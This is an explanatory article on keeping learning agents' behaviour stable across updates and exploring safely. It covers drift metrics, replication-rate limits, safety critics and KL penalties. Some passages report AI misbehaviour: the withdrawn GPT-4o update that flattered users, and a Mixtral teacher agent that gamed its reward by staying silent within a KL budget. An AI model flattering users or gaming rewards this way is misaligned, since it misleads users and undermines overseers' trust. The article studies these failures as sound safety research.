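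Suppose the policy recommends article A with probability 0.80 and article B with probability 0.20. The seed gives each combination of user and query a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the bot recommends A if the number is below 0.80 and B otherwise. A user whose number for a query is 0.30 therefore gets A every time they make that query. The bot still learns about both articles because some other users get B.

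This also reduces the effect of updates. If the next policy lowers the probability of recommending A from 0.80 to 0.75, only users with numbers between 0.75 and 0.80 get a different article, provided the bot still assigns numbers to the articles in the same order. They make up 5% of users, which equals the total variation between the two policies. With a fresh random draw each time, a user who asked once before the update and once after it would get a different article 35% of the time.

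With this method, a user who gets a poor exploratory answer will keep getting it until the policy changes. The method also relies on identifiers that differ between users. At one point, a supposedly unique identifier started arriving empty for a large fraction of the data, which disrupted the team's offline results. Users with empty identifiers who type the same query all get the same draw, so the bot no longer tries different answers to that query among them.

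### Exploring among plausible answers

The support team also advises against epsilon-greedy exploration, mainly for statistical reasons. With 20 actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the bot takes each action other than its first choice with a probability of only 0.005. If a new policy chooses one of those actions, the team has to count each matching record 200 times when estimating how well that policy would do. The researchers calculate that 100,000 recorded conversations are only about as informative as 1,000 if the new policy agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise acts at random.

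The team instead ranked the possible answers and gave higher-ranked ones more weight. For example, if three answers had weights of 8, 1.5 and 0.5, the bot would choose them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. Weighting by rank gave much more reliable estimates than epsilon-greedy had. Users probably benefited too, since a second-best answer is less jarring than one picked at random.

When training a new policy, the team also kept it close to the one that had collected the data. This increased the effective number of records by up to fivefold without substantially changing the average reward. Limiting KL divergence in either direction worked well, as did limiting other measures such as total variation. In this system, the choice of measure seems to have mattered less than having some limit, although the choice does matter in theory.

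Some behaviour must not change under any policy, such as respecting a user's request for a human agent. In the original design, other parts of the software could overrule the bot's choice afterwards, which also spoiled the data. In the new design, the software removes forbidden actions before the bot chooses, so the bot can't break such a rule even while exploring. The team protected only a few of the old rules this way. Most of the old rules turned out to be guesses by the original developers, such as a preference for step-by-step dialogues over support articles, and the bot became free to test them.

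### A separate limit for each kind of request

Voice assistants choose which of thousands of programs, called skills, handles a spoken request. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022) describes an agent at Amazon that learned to make these decisions from signs of user satisfaction, with limits on how much each new policy could change the decisions.

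They count any change in behaviour caused by replacing the current policy as exploration, whether it comes from a random draw or a new preference. This matches what users experience, since they can't tell the two apart. They limit these changes using the replication rate, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two policies. A rate of 99% means the new policy could handle 99 out of 100 requests as the old one would. A household that makes 20 requests a day would see about one changed result every five days.

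A single limit for all requests could leave some users badly exposed. If 1% of requests concern shopping, a new policy could change every shopping decision and still replicate 99% of decisions overall. Kachuee and Lee therefore let experts set a range for each kind of request. One of their test configurations looked like this:

| Kind of request | Required replication rate |
|---|---|
| Home automation, shopping, notifications | 99% to 100% |
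| Music | 90% to 97% |
| Knowledge | 80% to 95% |
| All others | 98% to 100% |

The upper limits are unusual because they require change. A new policy would break the rule for music if it handled every request exactly as before, or if it changed a fifth of them. The experts can therefore prevent unexpected changes in shopping while still making the agent try new ways of playing music.

During training, the agent is penalised when its replication rate falls outside the range. The size of the penalty is hard to choose, because a small one has little effect and a large one stops the agent from learning. A standard method keeps raising the penalty while any violation remains. Kachuee and Lee's method instead makes a trial update, checks how well the limits hold on a separate batch of data, and raises or lowers the penalty accordingly.

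They tested it on about 40 million recorded requests of 27 kinds. Compared with training without limits, training with the limits in the table reduced violations by 78%, averaged over the kinds of request, while the standard method reduced them by 62%. The expected reward was about 1% lower than without limits. Some violations remained, so the limits are not strict. Training also took two to three times as much computation.

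Kachuee and Lee also ran live tests in 2022, with a replication target of 99% for every kind of request. Each test lasted a week and covered about six million customers, half of whom kept the existing policy. The new method replicated 99.11% of the existing policy's decisions and raised the reward by 0.19%, a small but statistically significant gain. An older method, which randomly mixed a copy of the existing policy with a learned one, replicated 98.13% and left the reward essentially unchanged. The two methods ran in separate weeks, so they can be compared less directly with each other than with the existing policy.

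The two policies may agree less often in practice than the replication rate suggests. If the old and new policies both choose between two skills with equal probability, the replication rate is 100%, but a user who makes the same request twice gets a different skill half the time. Microsoft's method of fixing the seed would remove this variation. Small changes can also add up under any limit that applies only to single updates. After 50 updates that each replicate 99% of decisions, the assistant could handle half of all requests differently.

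### Limiting the size of each exploratory bid

When actions are quantities, developers can limit exploration by putting bounds on each action. Some production bidding systems multiply the policy's bid by a random factor and cut that factor off at fixed limits. With limits of 0.9 and 1.1, a $2 bid becomes a bid between $1.80 and $2.20. This keeps every bid close to the policy's original bid, whereas a KL limit on a Gaussian policy still allows an occasional extreme action.

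The bounds also restrict what the system can learn directly. If $4 would be the best bid, the system won't try it while its preferred bid is $2. Even if it moved its preferred bid to the top of the permitted range at every update, it would need eight updates to reach $4. But truncating the noise doesn't limit the updates. If a faulty estimate raises the preferred bid from $2 to $3 overnight, every bid then falls between $2.70 and $3.30, which the noise limits allow.

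### When an update is the problem

Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion system that Behdin and colleagues describe, updates much more often than the systems above. An Oralytics participant went through about ten updates in 70 days. If each of Cursor Tab's learning cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours ended in a release, a user could go through between 840 and 1,120 updates in the same period. Frequent updates needn't be disruptive, since each one can be small. But the company says the system came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users could notice that change. How abrupt it seemed would depend on how many updates it was spread over, which can't be determined from the overall figure.

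A single update can also change behaviour abruptly without any exploration. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's offline evaluations and small A/B tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

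Reducing random exploration would not have prevented this, because the new policy itself made flattering answers more likely. A limit on the distance between the old and new models might have helped, but only if OpenAI had measured that distance on conversations likely to elicit flattery. OpenAI was able to return to the previous version. Operators of an agent that updates itself every few hours can do the same only if they store copies of its earlier policies and work out which copy predates the problem.

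## How is behavioural stability tested?

To find the last policy from before a problem began, operators need a record of when the agent's behaviour changed. Most tests of learning agents instead record reward, which can stay level while behaviour changes. Reward can also drop while the policy stays the same, for instance because the agent's surroundings have changed. A test's setting determines what else it can reveal.

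| Setting | Changes it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small problems with a table of states | The exact change of policy in every state | Churn, because there is no neural network |
| Atari games | How often updates change the preferred action, over millions of updates | Whether a changed move would bother anyone |
| Simulated control | Jerky motion, and different ways of moving in repeated runs | Wear, and people nearby |
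| Physical robots | Shaking, damage and bystanders' reactions | Rare changes, because runs are few and slow |
| Simulated users built from trial records | Whether a trend in the policy could be due to chance | Reactions that the original trial never provoked |
| Live A/B tests | How real users respond when a new policy replaces the old one | Changes that build up over many updates |

Researchers can measure behavioural stability most exactly in settings without users. In a grid world with 25 states, they can calculate the total variation between two policies in every state, but they cannot test whether the difference would annoy users.

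Live tests measure real users' reactions, but those reactions are hard to interpret. If half of a voice assistant's customers are moved to a new policy and become less satisfied, the policy may be worse or only unfamiliar. Repeating the comparison with new customers, who aren't used to the old policy, would help separate the two explanations. Each of Amazon's live tests also covered only one policy replacement, so they couldn't measure the effect of a long series of replacements.

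### What an averaged learning curve hides

Researchers usually run a learning algorithm several times and plot the average reward, which can hide sudden changes in individual runs. Suppose ten agents are each evaluated ten times. Each earns 100 every time except once, when it earns nothing, and no two agents fail at the same evaluation. The average stays at 90 and the median at 100, but a deployed agent is a single run, so its users would experience the failure. Averaging hides sudden improvements too. If each agent instead jumps from 0 to 100 at a different evaluation, the average rises by only 10 at a time.

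Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed several metrics to expose such problems. Three of them measure variation within one run:

- Dispersion across time is the spread of the changes in reward from one evaluation to the next. It uses the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the changes, within a sliding window. Steady improvement therefore doesn't count as instability.
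- Short-term risk is the average of the worst changes between consecutive evaluations, such as the worst 20%. Statisticians call this kind of average the conditional value at risk.
- Long-term risk is the same kind of average for the drawdown, which is how far reward has fallen below its highest earlier level.

Suppose an agent's successive scores are 60, 70, 80, 50, 75, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60. Its dispersion, measured by the interquartile range, is 15. It would still be 15 if the score of 50 had been 20, because the interquartile range does not depend on extreme scores. The two worst changes are −30 and −5, so the short-term risk is their average, −17.5. The two worst drawdowns are −30 and −25, so the long-term risk is −27.5. The slow decline from 85 to 60 at the end accounts for almost half of the long-term figure but barely affects the short-term one.

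In the 2019 tests on simulated control tasks, SAC and TD3 had similar median rewards, but SAC was more reliable during training on every metric. Researchers still use the approach. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adapts the dispersion metrics to compare reward functions, and Khanna and colleagues used dispersion and drawdown to judge individual runs of EVEREST.

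The metrics can only detect changes that last long enough to affect an evaluation. For Atari, Chan and colleagues averaged reward over a million frames at a time, which is about 4.6 hours of play, so ten minutes of poor play would hardly change the average. DoubleDQN, which updates every 16 frames, makes 62,500 updates in each million-frame window.

The metrics also measure only reward, but testers could apply the same formulas to policy distances. The largest distances between successive policies would replace the largest drops in reward, and the distance from the original policy would replace the drawdown.

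### Do separate runs learn the same behaviour?

Hussing and colleagues do measure behaviour, but they compare different runs of an algorithm. They train ten agents separately on the same task and collect the states that the finished policies visit. For each pair of policies, p and q, they then calculate

divergence = average over states of ½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)]

Using both orders makes the measure symmetric. The algorithm's score is the average over all pairs, and a score of zero means that every run produced the same policy.

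The QED method makes the policy more random where separate runs would probably disagree. It relies on a theorem about softmax policies. If two runs' value estimates in a state differ by at most Δ, and both runs use a temperature of at least Δ/κ, the KL divergence between their policies there is at most 2κ. Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.5, and another values them at 0.5 and 1.0, so Δ is 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, each run takes its higher-valued action over 99% of the time, and the divergence is about 4.9. With κ = 0.25, the temperature rises to Δ/κ = 2. Each run then takes its higher-valued action 56% of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.03, well below the guaranteed limit of 0.5.

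An agent in training has no access to what other runs have learned, so QED uses disagreement between the agent's own two critics as a proxy for disagreement between runs. At each state, it samples eight actions from the current policy and raises the temperature if the critics differ strongly about them. As the critics come to agree, the temperature falls back to the level SAC would normally use. The proxy seems reasonable, since early disagreement between the critics predicted disagreement between runs fairly well across tasks (R² = 0.77).

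The researchers tested QED on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten runs of two million steps each. They added it to SAC and to MAD-SAC, a variant that also trains its critics on data from a learned model. With a well-chosen setting, QED cut the divergence between runs to about a hundredth of its original level without lowering the final reward. The strictest settings lowered reward by about 5% for MAD-SAC and more than 10% for SAC. For MAD-SAC, QED also reduced the variation in reward between runs by up to half.

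In one task, a simulated cheetah has to run. Without QED, one run started with a small hop, another with walking, and a third with a medium hop that led into a larger jump. With QED, every run started with a wide jump.

Extra randomness can lower the KL divergence between two policies even if their preferred actions are no closer together. For two Gaussian policies with fixed means and the same standard deviation, doubling that deviation divides the divergence by four. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the agents' actions. This fell too, so the agents did behave more alike by the end of training. But the higher temperature early in training probably makes each agent look more erratic during that period.

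Agreement between runs and gradual change within a run are separate properties. If ten agents all switched from walking to jumping in the same update, they would agree perfectly, although each had changed abruptly. An agent could also change gradually and still end up unlike the other nine. Users are most likely to notice disagreement between runs when developers retrain an agent from scratch, because the replacement comes from a new run.

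### When a more accurate system makes a worse team

People who work with a system learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but its remaining errors are now on elderly patients, so she may follow wrong predictions that she no longer checks.

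They call an update backward compatible if it makes no new errors, and measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

One study tested the effect on people with a game in which a player decides whether objects are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents. The player can also pay for a perfect answer, which leaves zero earnings for that object. Marvin starts with 80% accuracy, so a player who always accepts its advice earns nothing on average. A player who has learned when Marvin is wrong, and pays for the answer only then, earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

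Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. If it had been wrong about blue squares, a compatible update might leave it wrong only about small blue squares, so a player could keep the same habits and still earn 3.2 cents per object. If instead all the remaining errors, 15% of objects, fell where the player had learned to trust Marvin, a player with the same habits would accept correct advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%, and earn only 0.2 cents per object.

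Compared with no update, players in the 2019 experiment did better after a compatible update and worse after an incompatible one. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate, but players did worse because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee compatibility with the earlier model. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers for three high-stakes predictions, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger dataset improved performance every time, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility with little loss of performance at first, but very high compatibility did reduce performance.

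This work concerns predictions with known right answers, which a reinforcement learning agent often lacks. But it exposes a weakness of policy distance, which treats a corrected mistake the same as a new one. Testers who know the right actions in some test states should count new mistakes in those states separately.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) examines what happens when the quality of AI advice drops abruptly. Participants with a good AI adviser ended up choosing an advantageous move 70% of the time. When the advice got worse, this fell to 21% over the next five trials, then rose to 33% over the five after that. Their first choices, made without the AI, changed little, so the harm came from the bad advice.

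### Can people tell whether an update helped?

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to judge changes in a reinforcement learning agent's policy. They recruited 308 participants and analysed data from 280. The agent had to move around a grid, collecting balls of the right colour and avoiding lava. Each participant watched it and corrected moves that looked wrong. The system then switched to a new policy that matched the corrections, chosen from a small set trained in advance. This happened five times.

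The participants were in four groups. One group only received a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the same board as before, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants chose the better policy 42.0% of the time if they saw the same board and 72.7% of the time if they saw the board with the largest difference. The same board was better for judging local improvements. When an update had helped on that board, participants who saw it chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% in the largest-difference group.

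The participants knew that updates could make the agent worse, so a general warning wasn't enough to protect them. Their satisfaction was also a poor guide, since they rated the same-board demonstrations about as highly as the largest-difference ones, averaging 4.98 and 4.90 out of 7. Real users are usually in a harder position than either group because they can't watch the old and new policies side by side.

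### Do people notice slow changes less than sudden ones?

People may not notice even a sudden change. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had 252 participants use a face-recognition tool to identify people in American Civil War photographs. In each of eight searches, the tool used one of two models at random, and participants then said whether the model had changed since the previous search. The older model returned 378 results on average and the newer one 20, and the interface displayed these counts.

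Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in only 49% of 1,764 comparisons. They reported a change 57% of the time when it had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. They relied mainly on how accurate the tool seemed, and almost every search involved a new photograph, so differences between photographs probably obscured differences between models. An agent's exploration could similarly make it hard for users to notice a new policy.

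The evidence on slow change comes mainly from vision research. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed people a cartoon couch that slowly changed colour. Only 43 of 198 participants (22%) said they had noticed. When asked for the current colour, most chose one from earlier in the change. However, some participants saw only a small change, and no group saw a sudden one. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* describes videos that contain both slow and quick changes and calls the quick ones easier to detect.

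A couch that changes colour in front of someone is very different from an app whose behaviour changes over several weeks, and there seems to be no direct comparison of gradual and sudden changes in an AI system's behaviour. People probably notice gradual changes less, but then they could also miss a gradual decline. Either way, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same.

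Developers could show users changes in behaviour directly. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested a display that warns chat users when a language model's internal activity suggests that its behaviour is drifting. But users have to pay attention to the display. One participant ignored it and gave the model the highest possible empathy rating, although the display's empathy score had been negative on every turn.

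### A practical test for a learning agent

Developers can track most of these changes with a few measurements:

1. Before release, save the original policy and choose a fixed set of test states, such as 1,000 recorded situations. Most should reflect how often situations occur. Keep a separate group for rare but important ones.
2. After every update, calculate the new policy's probability of each action in every test state, including exploration.
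3. In each state, calculate the total variation between the new policy and the previous one, and between the new policy and the original. Record the average for each group and the average over the worst 5% of states.
4. Plot both distances and the reward against time, with a separate plot for every run.

Total variation suits this purpose better than KL divergence because it stays finite when a policy stops using an action. The table shows what the plots might look like for the reminder app, which starts with a 0.5 probability of sending a reminder and updates its policy weekly for ten weeks.

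| What the policy does | Distance from previous policy | Distance from original after ten weeks | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts steadily | 0.05 every week | 0.50 | Whether the original approval still applies |
| Goes back and forth | 0.05 every week | 0 | Near-ties and noisy updates |
| Jumps once | 0.50 in one week, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | The data behind that update |
| Stays the same | 0 | 0 | If users still report a change, the exploration and the surrounding software |

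Gradual drift and a sudden jump can leave a policy equally far from the original after ten weeks, so testers also need to measure its distance from the previous policy. Comparing both distances with the reward curve helps explain a fall in reward. If reward falls just after a jump in policy, the update is the likely cause. If it falls while both distances stay flat, something outside the policy has probably changed.

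Testers who can only estimate the action probabilities from samples also need to compare the measured drift with the difference that chance alone would produce. With 20 samples per state, two estimates for an unchanged policy that sends reminders half the time will differ by about 0.13 on average, which is more than the weekly drift in the table.

Testers can also track how irregularly a fixed but stochastic policy behaves by calculating the chance that two visits to the same state lead to different actions. This chance is 1 minus the sum of the squared action probabilities in that state.

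A fixed set of states becomes less representative as the agent meets new situations. Developers can add a second set later, but they should keep the first so that measurements remain comparable over time. After each update, they can also search recent records for the states where the old and new policies differ most, and have people review both policies' actions in those states. Solomon and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would catch more harmful updates this way than by replaying familiar cases.

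## Does stable behaviour make exploration safe?

Suppose a delivery robot moves its usual path one centimetre closer to the kerb every day. Nobody on the pavement would notice the daily change, and every update would satisfy a limit on step size, but after two months the path has moved 60 cm and a wheel drops into the road. A second robot chooses at random each morning among five routes. Its behaviour is unstable by almost any measure, but it harms nobody because all five routes are wide, level and empty.

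Safe exploration means avoiding harmful states or actions while learning. Researchers usually make this precise with a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward after each action. In his doctoral thesis, Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making this the standard formalism for safe exploration. The agent has to

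maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ χ

If the cost is 1 for a failure that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the probability of failing in an episode. A χ of 0.03 allows three failures per hundred episodes.

The separate cost matters because an agent can accept a penalty in exchange for more reward. If the penalty for a collision is 10 points, a route that earns 1 extra point per trip and causes a collision on one trip in 20 still gains the agent 0.5 points per trip on average. With χ at 0.03, the agent is not allowed to take that route on every trip, however much it earns.

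### Nearness as evidence of safety

Small steps help with safety when an action's similarity to tested actions is evidence that it is harmless. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, relies on this. It starts from a few settings that engineers know to be safe and assumes a limit on how fast the danger can grow as the settings change.

Suppose a robot's load must not sway by more than 10 cm. Trials show that the load sways by at most 4 cm at 1.0 m/s, and engineers know that each extra 0.1 m/s can add at most 3 cm. The robot can then safely try any speed up to 1.2 m/s, because 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. If the load sways by at most 5.5 cm at 1.2 m/s, the remaining margin of 4.5 cm lets the robot go up to 1.35 m/s. The range of speeds known to be safe grows in steps whose size depends on the remaining margin.

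The method fails if the assumed limit is wrong, for instance if the load starts to resonate at 1.1 m/s. It also can't reach a safe region on the far side of a dangerous one. And it doesn't ensure steady behaviour, because the robot can jump between any two speeds inside the safe set.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists two related rules from earlier research. The first allows only actions that probably lead to states similar to ones already observed, and the second allows only actions from which the agent can probably return. The second rule would have let the robot approach the kerb but not drop off it.

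### Overestimating danger

Many of these methods need someone to supply a safe starting set or a safe controller. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wanted to need only a signal that a catastrophic failure has just happened. An agent with no other information has to fail a few times to learn what to avoid, so they tried to make failures rare instead of ruling them out.

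Their method, CSC, trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. It works as follows:

1. Training raises the estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the data. Unfamiliar actions therefore tend to look more dangerous than they are.
2. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy. If the estimated danger is above a threshold, it draws again. If 100 draws all fail, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.
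3. After a batch of episodes, the agent improves its policy, subject to a limit on estimated failures and a KL limit on the change from the old policy.

The threshold in the second step is (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. More failures lower the threshold and make the agent more cautious.

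The KL limit is there because the failure estimates come from states that the old policy visited. Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a new policy's failure probability is at most

χ + sampling error − D/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γC/(1 − γ)²

Here δ is the KL limit, D is how much the critic overestimates danger on average, and C is the largest average change in failure probability that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and C = 0.01, the last term is 14, so the bound on failure probability is useless unless the overestimate cancels that term. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require a KL limit of about five billionths. Like Kakade and Langford's guarantee, this one requires far smaller steps than a practical algorithm could take.

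The researchers tested CSC in 2020 on five simulated tasks, including driving through a maze with traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred when χ was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen limit. A deployed agent would go through those episodes in front of its users unless the developers had first trained the critic on stored data.

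CSC's KL limit applies to the policy before the critic rejects any actions, so it doesn't bound the change users see either. If the critic rejects 30% of the policy's choices, the total variation distance between the policy and the robot's actual behaviour is 0.3. An update to the critic could therefore change the robot's behaviour abruptly even if the policy barely changed.

### Giving uncertain actions the benefit of the doubt

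An agent that overestimates danger may never find out that a safe option is safe. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a maze in which the cost of reaching the goal should stay below 5. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens 15% of the time. Its average cost is

0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7

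A limit of 5 on average cost permits the short path, although one trip in seven costs 20. A risk-averse agent instead limits the average cost of the worst 5% of trips, which on the short path is 20. It should therefore take the long path, which always costs 4 but earns less reward. An existing risk-averse algorithm, WCSAC, often got stuck and took neither path.

Their method, ORAC, adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC. It shifts the average exploratory action in the same way as Ciosek and colleagues' OAC, but its optimistic estimate also includes the cost:

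optimistic reward − w × optimistic cost

The optimistic cost is the average of several critics' worst-case estimates, minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The weight w is a learned value λ minus the gap between the cost limit and the optimistic cost, and it can't fall below zero. Suppose the critics' estimates average 8 with a standard deviation of 3, the limit is 10 and λ is 2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives an optimistic cost of 5. Then 2 − (10 − 5) = −3, so w is set to zero, and the agent ignores the cost and explores for reward alone. A cautious agent that added the standard deviation would get 11, which is over the limit, and avoid the action.

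In the maze, ORAC learned to take the long path in all ten runs, and WCSAC did in six. When the guard appeared only 10% of the time, ORAC learned it in eight runs and WCSAC in three. The table shows the finished policies' rewards on three other tasks, each followed by the average cost in the worst share of episodes.

| Task | Share of worst episodes | Cost limit | WCSAC: reward / cost | ORAC: reward / cost |
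|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 50% | 10 | 33.8 / 8.7 | 34.2 / 8.9 |
| Reaching a goal | 25% | 10 | 32.1 / 10.6 | 32.8 / 10.0 |
| Pressing buttons | 50% | 10 | 14.2 / 11.9 | 13.9 / 9.6 |
| Pressing buttons | 25% | 10 | 10.1 / 11.4 | 11.2 / 12.7 |
| Managing a building's energy | 5% | 720 | −1,418 / 700 | −1,299 / 703 |

The gains outside the maze are small, most are within the variation between runs, and all are for policies evaluated after training. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC aims for safe policies at deployment and doesn't guarantee safe exploration, which an agent that learns in deployment needs.

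ORAC's exploration isn't especially close to the current policy either. At the start of training, the shift is four standard deviations, so the total variation distance between the exploratory policy and the main one is about 0.95 for a single action component. The shift shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training. If an agent never stops learning, its developers would have to choose a permanent shift, and these tests don't show what size would be safe.

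### Is it enough to stay close to a trusted policy?

Developers of language models usually penalise a model for moving away from a base model, in the hope that a high reward won't then lead to strange behaviour. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is best under a KL penalty of strength β:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

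Suppose a harmful action has a base probability of one in a million and earns 1 point more reward than every other action. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is 485 million and the action becomes almost certain. If the base probability is exactly zero, it stays zero whatever the reward. The protection therefore depends on how low a probability the base policy gives to harmful actions.

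*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; published at UAI 2025) argues that a learned base policy doesn't firmly enough rule out actions the trusted policy would never take. The trusted policy is typically that of the people the base model imitates. Suppose careful human drivers never mount the kerb, but an imitator that has watched a limited number of trips gives it a 1% chance. The KL divergence of the humans from the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator looks accurate. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the humans, because it sometimes mounts the kerb and they never do.

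More training data would correct this example. The paper's main theorem concerns situations that the data don't cover, and the argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the humans would never take, because it has too little evidence.
2. An agent that seeks reward can exploit this uncertainty by making such actions much more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
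4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

The proof uses an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the humans' behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For each explanation, there is another that matches it until an unprecedented event, such as the first snowfall, and then switches to maximising reward. Both fit the data equally well, so if the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. The agent can therefore switch to maximising reward after the first snowfall with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however long it goes on behaving that way. More data helps only as the simplest unprecedented events occur and stop being unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly.

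Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, whom Mixtral also simulated, and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The agent used much of its budget in the first few replies to establish the silence, and continuing it used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent managed to establish the silence only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

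When the researchers lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget at 20 nats, the average KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word) fell, yet a larger share of the teacher's replies were empty. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token. This problem differs from drift over many updates, because a single policy can use up its whole budget at the start of an episode and behave strangely from then on.

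The experiment supports steps 1, 2 and 4 but not step 3, since the high reward that silence earns is not what makes it simple. The researchers also say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. The theorem is about an imitator that nobody could build, so it doesn't establish what size of KL budget is dangerous for a real imitator.

Limiting total variation instead would be worse. With a limit of 0.05, the agent may give a 5% probability to something the trusted policy never does. Cohen and colleagues proved that only reward-maximising actions gain probability under such a limit. Total variation is always finite, which makes it convenient for monitoring but weak as a safeguard.

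### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy in the same paper is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. Suppose three models give "turn left" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and "turn right" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The lowest values are 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

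If the set contains the true model, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the trusted person would. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person, and never takes an action the person would never take. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. But the method takes too much computation to run exactly, so the researchers couldn't test it. They suggest approximating it with several models but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. An agent that stays this close to human behaviour may also miss strategies better than any human's.

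In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that both each token and a summary of the whole conversation would have to look normal. The reader didn't test the idea, but the silent teacher would probably fail the summary check. However, summarising can't increase the KL divergence between two policies, so a limit on summaries constrains the agent further only if it is stricter than the limit on the full text.

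### The danger of trying everything

A limit on distance at least stops the agent from trying some things. Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied an agent with no such limit and proved that thorough exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates it. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal, which means that in any computable environment its performance approaches the best still possible from wherever it has ended up. (The strong version of the theorem requires this at every late step, and a slightly weaker version requires it only on average.)
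- In the real environment, no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward for ever.

Under these assumptions, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable situation in which a fixed sequence of actions would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. The agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. In the real world, losing that ability would mean losing many others too.

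The proof works because an agent can't rule out that its next attempt will succeed. Suppose it has tried something 50 times without success. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives maximum reward forever once it makes a 51st attempt. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%.

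Stable behaviour only delays the danger, because an agent that has to try everything will still reach every behaviour, even if it changes gradually. But the theorem sets no timescale, so developers might retire a system long before the danger arose. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that rule out some possibilities by assumption, as SafeOpt does with its limit on how fast danger grows. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Garcelon and colleagues' reward floor for continuing tasks relies on this assumption.

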